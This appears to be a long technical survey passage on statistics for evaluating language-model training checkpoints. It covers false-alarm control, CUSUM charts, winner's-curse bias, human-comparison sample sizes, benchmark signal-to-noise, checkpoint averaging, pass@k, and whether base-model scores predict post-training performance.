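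Since unchanged results contribute nothing, a team can save money by leaving out questions whose results rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 whose result was the same every time. Dropping these would nearly halve the cost of a test and still keep 1,662 of the 1,864 changed results in a later comparison. During training, a team would have to reselect the questions regularly, because later checkpoints can answer questions that early ones always get wrong.

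The gain from pairing depends on how consistently the model answers the same question. The 65 changed results in the worked example are plausible for a model that nearly always repeats its answer. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang finds that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p) when each model answers once. At 60 percent accuracy, that is about 240 changed results per 1,000 questions. A net loss of 15 would then be only about one standard error, and a team would need repeated answers to each question to tell whether the fall was real.

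Results from neighbouring checkpoints can serve as repeated tests. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With one answer per problem, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors. After averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, it led by 3.5 standard errors. Averaging needs no extra testing, since the team has already tested those checkpoints, but it makes the score slower to reflect a sudden fall.

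Even a convincing difference between two models does not show that a change in the training recipe caused it. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random numbers they started from. The standard deviation of the ten models' scores was 1.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. The 95 percent margins for a single model were much wider, at 4.0 and 0.9 points. Madaan and colleagues suggest that the narrower spread across models lets developers distinguish between recipes more finely.

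Wang objects that all ten models answered the same questions, so the spread between their scores leaves out data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions. The objection is right if the developer wants to know whether a recipe improves programming in general, but the spread across starting points is the right measure for judging whether it improves the score on those 164 problems.

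### False alarms from many looks

A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the cases where nothing has changed. A team that tracks 30 benchmarks over 100 checkpoints makes 3,000 comparisons, so it should expect about 150 false alarms even if nothing is wrong with the run. If the benchmarks are independent, 79 percent of checkpoints will set off at least one. People who see this many false alarms soon learn to ignore real ones too.

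The crudest remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by 3,000, the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the run below 5 percent, but an alarm then requires a score to fall by more than 4.1 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for one planned test. With the paired standard error of 0.8 points, the smallest fall that raises an alarm increases from 1.3 points to 3.3, so the test would catch a collapse but miss a slow decline.

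A team can also make fewer comparisons by combining the benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues give three methods. One pools all the gains and losses as if they came from a single large benchmark, which works best when the model has got slightly worse at everything. Another takes the most striking fall on any benchmark and calculates how often chance would produce one as large somewhere in the set. The third, Fisher's method, combines the benchmarks' p-values, each of which is the probability that chance alone would produce a fall at least as large as the one observed. It works reasonably well whether the decline is widespread or confined to a few benchmarks. For one altered model, the pooled test gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.21, while the other two gave about 0.01, as one would expect if the damage were confined to a few skills.

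None of this uses the order of the scores. Five slightly low scores in a row are more worrying than five scattered over a run, and a cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, accounts for this. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), quality engineers often cite a 1954 paper by Page for this chart, and researchers who study drift in machine learning use an equivalent chart called the Page-Hinkley test.

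To set one up, the team first estimates the average score and its standard deviation from a stretch in which the model was stable. It then keeps a running total. At every checkpoint it adds the number of standard deviations by which the new score is below the average, and subtracts an allowance, k. If the total drops below zero, the team resets it to zero, and if it passes a limit, h, the chart raises an alarm:

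new total = max(0, old total + (average − score)/standard deviation − k)

The allowance is half the fall the team wants to catch, measured in standard deviations. The university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explain that this choice gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms. The invented series below uses an average of 60 percent, a standard deviation of 1 point, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The model gets worse after the third checkpoint.

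| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 60.4 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The alarm comes at checkpoint 10, although no single score was as much as two points below average.

A control chart gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real change. According to the online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chart with these settings that watches for both rises and falls gives one false alarm in 465 checks on average, and takes an average of 10.4 checks to catch a shift of one standard deviation. Over 3,000 checks, that means six or seven false alarms, compared with 150 for a team that reacts to every low score at the 5 percent level. But that team would catch a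 fall of the same size after about four checks. If checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, the chart's delay means about 60,000 more steps of training on what may be bad data.

Large falls take less time to detect, about four checks for a fall of two standard deviations. For very large falls, a rule that flags any score three or more standard deviations from the average is slightly faster, and the textbook notes that engineers often run both. It also describes a variant, suited to a run that has just gone back to an earlier checkpoint, in which the total restarts at half the limit instead of zero. The chart then catches a one-standard-deviation shift after 6.4 checks on average, with only slightly more frequent false alarms.

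Control charts suit training runs less well than they suit factories. Scores should rise during pretraining, so the team has to measure the shortfall from an expected curve, such as that of an earlier run, rather than from a fixed average. The team should also estimate the standard deviation from the run itself, because the formula for a single score includes data noise that is the same at every checkpoint. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise also differs between benchmarks. If a model judge grades the outputs, an alarm may mean that the judge has changed, a problem that *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses. Regrading some old outputs would be a simple check.

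Repeated looks can also lead to false claims within a single comparison, when a team checks the results as they come in and stops once they look clear. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5 percent produced at least one false claim in 30 to 51 percent of the runs.

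Their solution uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of the current total on every question. If the gambler bets a quarter of the total that the new checkpoint is worse, each loss by that checkpoint multiplies the money by 1.25, each gain multiplies it by 0.75, and an unchanged result has no effect. When the new checkpoint is not actually worse, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money will ever reach 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every question and stop as soon as it reaches 20 units. The reciprocal of the total is an always-valid p-value.

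The freedom to look repeatedly also reduces the test's power to detect a real change. With 40 losses and 25 gains, the gambler ends up with 1.25⁴⁰ × 0.75²⁵, or about 5.7 units, for a p-value of 0.18, compared with 0.04 from the test that allows only one look. A team that tracks 30 benchmarks this way also has to raise the target from 20 units to 600 to keep the overall error rate at 5 percent.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

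Developers often test many checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. That score is biased upwards, even if each individual score is unbiased, because a checkpoint is more likely to come first if its errors happened to be in its favour. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the best score among 4 equally good candidates with independent errors is on average 1.03 standard errors too high, and among 16 it is 1.77 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the best score among 16 equally good checkpoints would be about 2.7 points too high on average.

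Real checkpoints differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true ability and e is the standard deviation of their separate errors, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is s²/(s² + e²). When s and e are equal, half the lead is due to luck. Errors that all the checkpoints share, such as those from an unusually easy set of questions, do not affect which one wins.

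The bias is worst on small tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of a team's reinforcement learning runs, describes choosing checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. When the team scored them again on 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. This is about what the theory predicts, because at 30 percent accuracy the standard error on 36 questions is 7.6 points. The same version of the model was still the best of its family, though.

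*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a similar choice based on a test with only 19 items. Each released checkpoint had the highest score in its run. A difference between 18 and 19 correct answers is too small to rank two checkpoints, but each run had an unbroken series of checkpoints with at least 18, which a single lucky result can't explain.

Hu and Tang measured the bias in a related setting, in which Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on questions not used in the selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The bias can be much smaller when the candidates are alike. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which studied software that searches for good conventional prediction models, found a bias of only 0.27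 points with 80 candidates, a fifth of the theoretical bound.

Choosing the top scorer is still usually sensible, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend choosing on one set of questions and measuring on another, and repeating this over many random splits so that the result does not depend on a single split. The second set has to be large enough to give precise estimates. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A team can also avoid the selection by deciding in advance which checkpoint to report. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), picking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark gave averages 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than using one from a fixed point in training.

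### How many human comparisons a team needs

The same arithmetic applies when people choose between two outputs, and it limits human testing more severely because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In the earlier example of 200 comparisons, the new checkpoint's win rate of 55.5 percent has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it is only 1.7 standard errors above 50 percent.

To plan a test, the team chooses how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to detect a real difference. The usual choices are 5 percent and 80 percent, which correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. Near an even result, one verdict has a variance of about 0.25. Miller's formula for the number of comparisons, with δ as the distance of the true win rate from 50 percent, then becomes

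n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

For a win rate of 52 percent, δ is 0.02 and n is about 4,900. The corresponding Elo lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.52/0.48), or 14 points.

| True win rate | Elo lead | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 785 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 |

The formula accounts for disagreement between raters by treating each verdict as the toss of a slightly weighted coin, but it doesn't account for correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. If five people judge every pair of outputs and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the team needs 2.2 times as many verdicts, or about 10,800 instead of 4,900.

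Ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, show how large the error can be. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered two identical copies of a model. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Companies could also test several versions in private and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had margins like these, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

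At three minutes each, 4,900 comparisons take 245 hours, so doing this for 100 checkpoints would take one person about 12 years. Dividing 4,900 comparisons among the 100 checkpoints leaves 49 for each, enough to reliably detect only a win rate of about 70 percent or more. People can therefore usefully judge a model at only a few important moments, such as the end of a training stage, before a release, or when an automated score indicates a possible problem that people need to check. Each time, a team needs at least hundreds of comparisons, and thousands if a two-point difference would affect the decision.

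*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies the gambler's betting method to human verdicts to reduce the number needed. An algorithm predicts people's preferences and uses the predictions to choose the next prompt, but only human verdicts count as evidence. The test stops as soon as one model has a convincing lead, so a clear winner needs few comparisons and people spend most of their time on closely matched models.

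The other is to compare the newest version with an older one. If each of five successive updates wins only 49 percent of comparisons against the version before it, a team would need 19,600 comparisons to detect any one of the declines. But the losses add up to about 35 Elo points, so the team could detect the total decline with fewer than 800 comparisons between the newest version and the oldest.

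## Experiments on which scores track progress in pretraining

A team can measure a score precisely and still learn little from it. If small models trained on 25 candidate datasets all score about 25 percent on a four-option test, they are doing no better than guessing, and a longer test won't separate them. A clear difference between two small models doesn't help either if it reverses at the size the team wants to build. Researchers have looked for scores that avoid both problems, mostly by training many models and checking which early results held up.

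### Choosing data with small models

Developers who can afford only one large training run usually use small models to choose its data. They train a small model on each candidate dataset and keep the dataset whose model scores best. They rarely learn whether they chose well, because that would require training the large model on the rejected datasets too. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by training a larger model on every candidate dataset, at a size they could afford to train repeatedly.

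The team assembled 25 "data recipes". A recipe might be a collection of web pages and other texts, the same collection without its computer code, or a more strictly filtered version. On each recipe they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each size three times, starting from different random numbers, for a total of 1,050 models. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on about 100 billion tokens. To save money, the team stopped the second and third runs of the smaller models a quarter of the way through.

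The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. In each pair, the true winner is the recipe whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score over the three runs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the same recipe wins with the small models, and guessing would give 50 percent. For models with 150 million parameters, scored on the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, decision accuracy was about 80 percent. About 60 of the 300 choices were therefore wrong, though many of them presumably involved recipes of nearly equal quality, where a mistake matters little. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller experiment uses about 2 percent as much as the larger one.

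A more elaborate approach is to train models of several sizes on each recipe, fit a curve through their scores and extrapolate it to the large model. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. But their target models were small by current standards, so the experiment does not show how often a ranking at 1 billion parameters would hold at several hundred billion.

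Some benchmarks predicted the outcome far better than others. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave useful predictions with 1/100,000 of the target run's compute. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, gave better than trivial predictions only from unfinished checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

*Signal and Noise*, also from the Allen Institute for AI, uses these models to explain why benchmarks differ so much. It compares two quantities on each of 30 benchmarks:

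signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / mean, across the last few checkpoints of one model

Suppose 25 small models score between 40 and 46 percent, with a mean of 43. The signal is 6/43, or 0.14. If the last checkpoints of one model also average 43, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the noise is 0.6/43, or 0.014. The ratio of signal to noise is then 10. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the ratio would be 2, and the models' ranking would depend heavily on which checkpoint of each model the team tested.

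The noise can be large even at the end of training. On ARC Challenge, the harder companion to ARC Easy, a 1-billion-parameter model's scores spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. To measure other sources of variation, the researchers also trained ten models with different random starting points and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these runs also varied more between late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A team can therefore estimate the noise from checkpoints it has already saved instead of repeating training runs.

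The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, which accounts for about 63 percent of the variation in accuracy between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. The 0.791 is probably a little too high, because the researchers considered more than 20 definitions of spread and kept the one with the highest correlation, although many of the others gave similar results.

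SQuAD, a reading test, is one exception. It has one of the highest ratios among 1-billion-parameter models, at 23.8, but the ranking of 150-million-parameter models matches the larger models' ranking in only 60 percent of pairs. A high ratio at one size shows that the benchmark separates models of that size, but the qualities that separate small models may differ from those that separate large ones.

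### Three ways to improve a benchmark

The simplest of the three remedies in *Signal and Noise* is to leave out the noisy parts of a test. The researchers ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio. Keeping only the best 16 gave a higher ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions, keeping only the best six subtests raised it by 5 points. The researchers suspected that noisy subjects contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5 percent of questions have errors, ten were among the 20 noisiest. About seven would be expected by chance, so the overlap only mildly supports their suspicion.

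Another remedy is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. When researchers used 60-million-parameter models to predict how 1-billion-parameter models would rank by mean score across all 30 benchmarks, averaging checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. On most individual benchmarks, the change was less than a point. Averaging also helped when a team compared two unfinished runs to decide which to stop.

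The mean gain from averaging checkpoints is modest, but averaging matters more for some tests than for others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 12 pairs of models. One model in each pair trained first on an artificial language of brackets. The difference in average score on downstream tasks had the same sign in every pair, whichever checkpoints the researchers averaged. For BLiMP, a grammar test, they concluded that a single checkpoint was not enough to tell whether a difference between two models was real.

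Of the remedies, replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer has the largest effect. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio among 1-billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of predicting their ranking from 150-million-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
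| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

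The gains are largest in maths and programming because small models solve almost none of those problems, so all 25 recipes score close to zero and their ranking is mostly luck. But the models still differ in how much probability they assign to a correct solution, and those differences appear long before the models can generate one.

*Signal and Noise* defines decision accuracy with the same score for small and large models. The 90 percent for competition maths therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones, which is easier than predicting how many problems the larger ones will solve. Magnusson and colleagues tried the harder task on their multiple-choice benchmarks, always predicting the large model's accuracy. Using the probability of the correct answer as the small-scale score, they got more than 80 percent of decisions right on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag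 with 0.01 percent of the target compute, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. For five of the ten benchmarks, raw probability worked better at small sizes than accuracy did. It also beat measures that penalize probability given to wrong answers.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern for the choice of batch size. Across three models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, scores on eight benchmarks varied much more than validation loss, but where the scores showed a clear optimal batch size, it was close to the optimum for loss.

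The Olmo 3 team at the Allen Institute, which already used bits per byte for small models, applied these findings by dropping BoolQ, keeping other noisy tests out of the average, and replacing random subsets of 1,000 questions with full benchmarks. BoolQ is a poor guide probably because a model that does not understand the passages can still gain or lose several points by changing how often it answers "yes". Full benchmarks reduce sampling error. A test with 10,000 questions has about a third of the standard error of one with 1,000. But adding questions helps only if they are as informative as the existing ones, and *Signal and Noise* found benchmarks whose signal-to-noise ratio was higher with a tenth of the questions.

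A competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference asked entrants to design new tests of scientific knowledge for the early stages of training. The organisers provided checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens of training for three small models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. They judged each entry partly on whether its ranking of the models was consistent with their ranking after 1 trillion tokens. This criterion is the same as decision accuracy, except that it compares earlier and later checkpoints instead of smaller and larger models.

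### Sudden abilities

The choice between accuracy and a smoother score is also central to a dispute about whether models acquire abilities suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which models scored at chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues argued in the same year that dangerous abilities might appear just as abruptly. Whether they do matters for Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which are based on the assumption that progress is fairly smooth.

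Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates their argument with tasks whose accuracy leaps upwards while the probability of the correct tokens improves smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if the model gets all of them right. If it gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gives a correct answer with probability q¹⁰:

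| Accuracy per token | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers fully correct | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

The model's per-token accuracy rises by 30 points in the first step, but its overall score reaches only 11 percent. Over the next two steps, per-token accuracy rises by another 15 points and the overall score climbs to 60 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this argument to any benchmark that reports only how often an underlying score exceeds a threshold. Results on such a benchmark can jump abruptly even when the whole distribution of underlying scores shifts smoothly.

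According to this argument, the jumps should disappear under a smooth metric, but in some cases they don't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) measures the probability of the correct token, which has no threshold, and finds that some capabilities still arise sharply, both during training and as model size increases. Chance partly determines which runs acquire a capability and at which step. The paper traces these jumps to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Altering the activity of a few heads brought out a capability in a model that had not yet shown it.

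Some apparent jumps therefore come from the metric, while others are real changes inside the model. A team that tracks a smooth score alongside accuracy can tell the two apart afterward, but neither score will necessarily show that a real jump is coming. An average over many benchmarks is even less likely to show it, because one skill can improve suddenly while the average rises slowly. Predicting a jump might require looking inside the model, for example with a probe, a small model trained to predict task scores from a larger model's internal activity.

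### Averaging checkpoints and allowing several attempts

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, take a different approach to noise. Instead of averaging the scores of recent checkpoints, they average the parameters and test the resulting model. If θ stands for all the parameters of a checkpoint and T for the latest one, the averaged model is

θ_avg = (θ_T + θ_(T−1) + … + θ_(T−N+1)) / N

Training then continues from the latest original checkpoint, so the averaging does not affect the run. If the random errors in N checkpoints were independent, averaging would divide their variance by N. Neighbouring checkpoints share part of their errors, so the real reduction is smaller.

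Averaging checkpoints usually improves a model as well as steadying its score, which is why the Bielik team uses it to build its models. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) tried merging every pair of 11 checkpoints of the Chinese model Baichuan 2. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the average of the checkpoints at 1.98 and 2.2 trillion tokens scored 56.65 percent, compared with 54.98 percent for the later checkpoint alone. Averaging distant checkpoints worked poorly. The average of those at 0.22 and 2.2 trillion tokens scored 25.26 percent, barely more than the early checkpoint alone. *QAM* (2026) proposes a more careful way of weighting the checkpoints. Its merged model beat the latest single checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons, but beat the best single checkpoint for each task in only 147.

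An averaged model therefore tends to score higher than the latest checkpoint would on its own. Wang and colleagues treat the averaged model as an approximation of what the checkpoint would become after annealing, the last phase of pretraining, in which the training algorithm makes smaller and smaller adjustments. This makes the score useful for forecasting how the finished base model will perform, but less useful for catching damage quickly, because good older checkpoints in the average can partly offset a bad new one.

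The other half of the method is pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If it solves the problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p, so they generate n answers, at least as many as k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer:

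pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5 percent, and pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45 percent.

A larger k makes progress on hard problems easier to see. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 5 to 6 percent per attempt, pass@1 rises by one point, while pass@16 rises from 56 to 63 percent. On easy problems, a larger k makes progress harder to see. A model that succeeds half the time already has a pass@16 above 99.9 percent, so any further gain in reliability would barely change the score. Pass@k also makes little sense for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options would give a pass@4 of 68 percent.

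Wang and colleagues measure how steadily scores rise with Kendall's τ, which is the share of checkpoint pairs in which the later one scores higher, minus the share in which it doesn't. If 36 of the 45 pairs among ten checkpoints are in the right order, τ is (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6. In a run of 1 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, τ averaged 0.65 over four maths and programming benchmarks. Averaging five checkpoints raised it to 0.73, using pass@16 raised it to 0.72, and doing both raised it to 0.81. Using both methods also gave the best results for the other two models. For one of these, with 1 billion parameters, the paper lists an average of 0.562 with pass@16 alone, but the four scores beside it average 0.71, so the listed average appears to be an error.

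Some of the improvement from averaging is automatic, because two successive averages of five checkpoints share four checkpoints and any moving average looks smoother than the original series. The benefit also varied across benchmarks. With four checkpoints in each average, τ rose from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE, a reading test, but fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU. Averages of 12 checkpoints, spaced 12.5 billion tokens apart, did worse than averages of eight on most benchmarks.

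On GSM8K, τ was 0.50 for pass@1 and 0.72 for pass@16. Pass@16 probably rises more steadily because it measures something different, which is how many problems the model can solve at least once in 16 attempts. The paper presents pass@16 mainly as a way to reduce measurement noise, but that explanation is doubtful. The researchers generated 16 answers per problem, and with n and k both at 16, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, just as with a single answer. Averaging the same 16 answers would have given a less noisy pass@1.

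Generating 16 answers also takes nearly 16 times as much computation as generating one, so a team might reserve this test for a few checkpoints. Ant Group, which employs several of the researchers, used the method when it built its Ling 2.0 models.

### Warning signs outside the benchmarks

*No Second Run* (2026) describes how a new team trained 801-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. About 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. The team stopped two pilot runs at 1 and 3 trillion tokens, then trained the model on 11.8 trillion. The team used benchmark scores as well as AI agents that monitored the model's internal statistics and read its outputs.

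One of those statistics, MaxVio, measures how unevenly a layer spreads work across its experts. It is the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average, so a value of 14 means that the busiest expert handles 15 times the average load. In the second pilot, MaxVio in layer 15 passed 14, while the figure for the whole model looked normal. After the team changed several training settings, MaxVio in the same layer was about 5 after 3 trillion tokens of the main run. It then rose steeply until about 6 trillion tokens, while benchmark gains shrank.

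The paper suggests that MaxVio might reveal problems before benchmark scores do. One run is weak evidence for this, since benchmark gains usually shrink as training goes on. The paper's fine-tuning tests further weaken the claim, because they show that the model was still improving during part of the apparent plateau.

Reading outputs gave clearer results. Given only the word "deepseek", a pilot model produced something resembling a secret access key and then repeated a block of configuration text until it ran out of space. When asked to recommend a dinner, it wrote a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The agents wrote detectors for these patterns and searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data. They traced the first pattern to poorly cleaned configuration files and the second to a set of artificial questions, and people approved the corrections. A benchmark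 score would probably not have identified either fault, because a damaged dataset lowers many scores slightly and the drop doesn't show which data caused it.

After 1 trillion tokens of training, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. These gains show that the whole process worked, but because the team changed the data and the training settings together, the effect of any one correction can't be determined from the scores.

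### Whether a better base model makes a better finished model

Most people use a model only after post-training, so a base model's scores matter mainly for predicting how it will perform then. Wang and colleagues tested such predictions on 12 small models that they had pretrained with different settings and then fine-tuned identically. When they ranked the base models by a single answer to each problem, 33 of the 66 pairs of models changed order after fine-tuning, so the ranking was no better than chance. When they used pass@16 instead, only 15 pairs (23 percent) changed order.

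One plausible reason is that a base model can often solve a problem but fails to present the answer properly, which fine-tuning quickly corrects. In 16 attempts the model is likely to present the answer properly at least once, so pass@16 comes closer to measuring the ability that will remain after fine-tuning. The 66 pairs are weaker evidence than 66 independent comparisons would be, because each of the 12 models appears in many of them.

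*No Second Run* made a similar comparison within one large run. It fine-tuned 23 checkpoints of 801-30B-A3B on a small collection of maths, science, programming and instruction-following data, about 6.3 billion tokens, and scored each checkpoint before and after. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the base score stayed around 61 while the score after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base score was again almost flat while the fine-tuned score rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A team that watched only the base score might have ended the run early or changed a training recipe that was still improving the model.

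Base and fine-tuned scores also ranked the checkpoints differently. Their Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among 10 later ones. The team interprets this as a sign that base scores don't capture a model's "headroom", its potential to improve in post-training. That may be right, but the team scored base and fine-tuned models on different sets of benchmarks, so some of the disagreement may only reflect differences in the skills tested. It also fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, which leaves small differences uncertain.

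The published scores also support a simpler forecast, that later checkpoints score higher after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between a checkpoint's position in the run and its fine-tuned score is about 0.96 in both groups, so picking the latest checkpoint would have worked better than picking the one with the best base score. Fine-tuning is still useful for checking that a run is improving, and the 23 tests here used only about 230 billion tokens, or 2 percent of the pretraining total, counting two passes through the data for the earlier group.

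The same paper proposes measuring how fast a model learns from fine-tuning data. It fits the line

score = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

where N is the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ the amount at the first test, b the score at that point, and k the gain from each tenfold increase. To reach a target score s, the model needs N₀ × 10^((s − b)/k). Suppose one model starts at 50 and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while another starts at 44 and gains 10. To reach 60, the first needs 100 times the initial data and the second only 40 times, so the model with the lower starting score is the better choice if enough data are available.

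Later pretraining checkpoints are not always better starting points for fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues (2025), cited in *TailSFT* (2026), found that extra pretraining can lower a model's loss and still make it harder to adapt. In their best-known example, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that chat quality neither fell nor improved late in pretraining. Chat models built from late checkpoints won nearly 50 percent of comparisons against one built from the final checkpoint. With later checkpoints, the chat models' loss kept falling on conversations like those in the fine-tuning data, but stalled or rose slightly on others.

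It is unclear why 801-30B-A3B kept improving when the OLMo model did not. At 2.3 trillion tokens, the OLMo model had been trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, while 801-30B-A3B was trained on fewer than 400 in its whole run. But the figure for 801-30B-A3B rises to nearly 4,000 if only the parameters active at one time are counted, so the ratio alone is not enough to explain the difference.

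Forecasts look much better when the models differ widely. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) estimates how well base models will later work as coding agents by computing their bits per byte on actions in software tasks. Across ten base models, the rank correlation between this score and their finished versions' results on SWE-bench Verified reached 0.96. Unrelated models can differ by tens of points, so almost any sensible measure will rank the strong ones above the weak. A score that works well for comparing companies' models can still fail at choosing a checkpoint, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run may differ by a point or less.

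Fine-tuning a checkpoint before testing it only partly solves the problem, because reinforcement learning or preference training often follows. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took one partly pretrained model and continued training it in six ways that differed only in the last 500 million tokens, at most 1 percent of what had come before. After identical fine-tuning, the six models scored within about a point of each other on instruction following, refusals and ability. But when all six then received the same further training, their results differed widely, whether that training used preference optimization or reinforcement learning. None of the researchers' tests after fine-tuning had revealed the difference.

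Reinforcement learning can even reverse the ranking of fine-tuned models. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen programming model for different lengths of time before reinforcement learning. A version that had passed through the fine-tuning data once then reached a pass@10 of 82 percent, while one that had passed through it 5.8 times peaked at 53 percent. The version with the best pass@1 after fine-tuning was the worst starting point for reinforcement learning.

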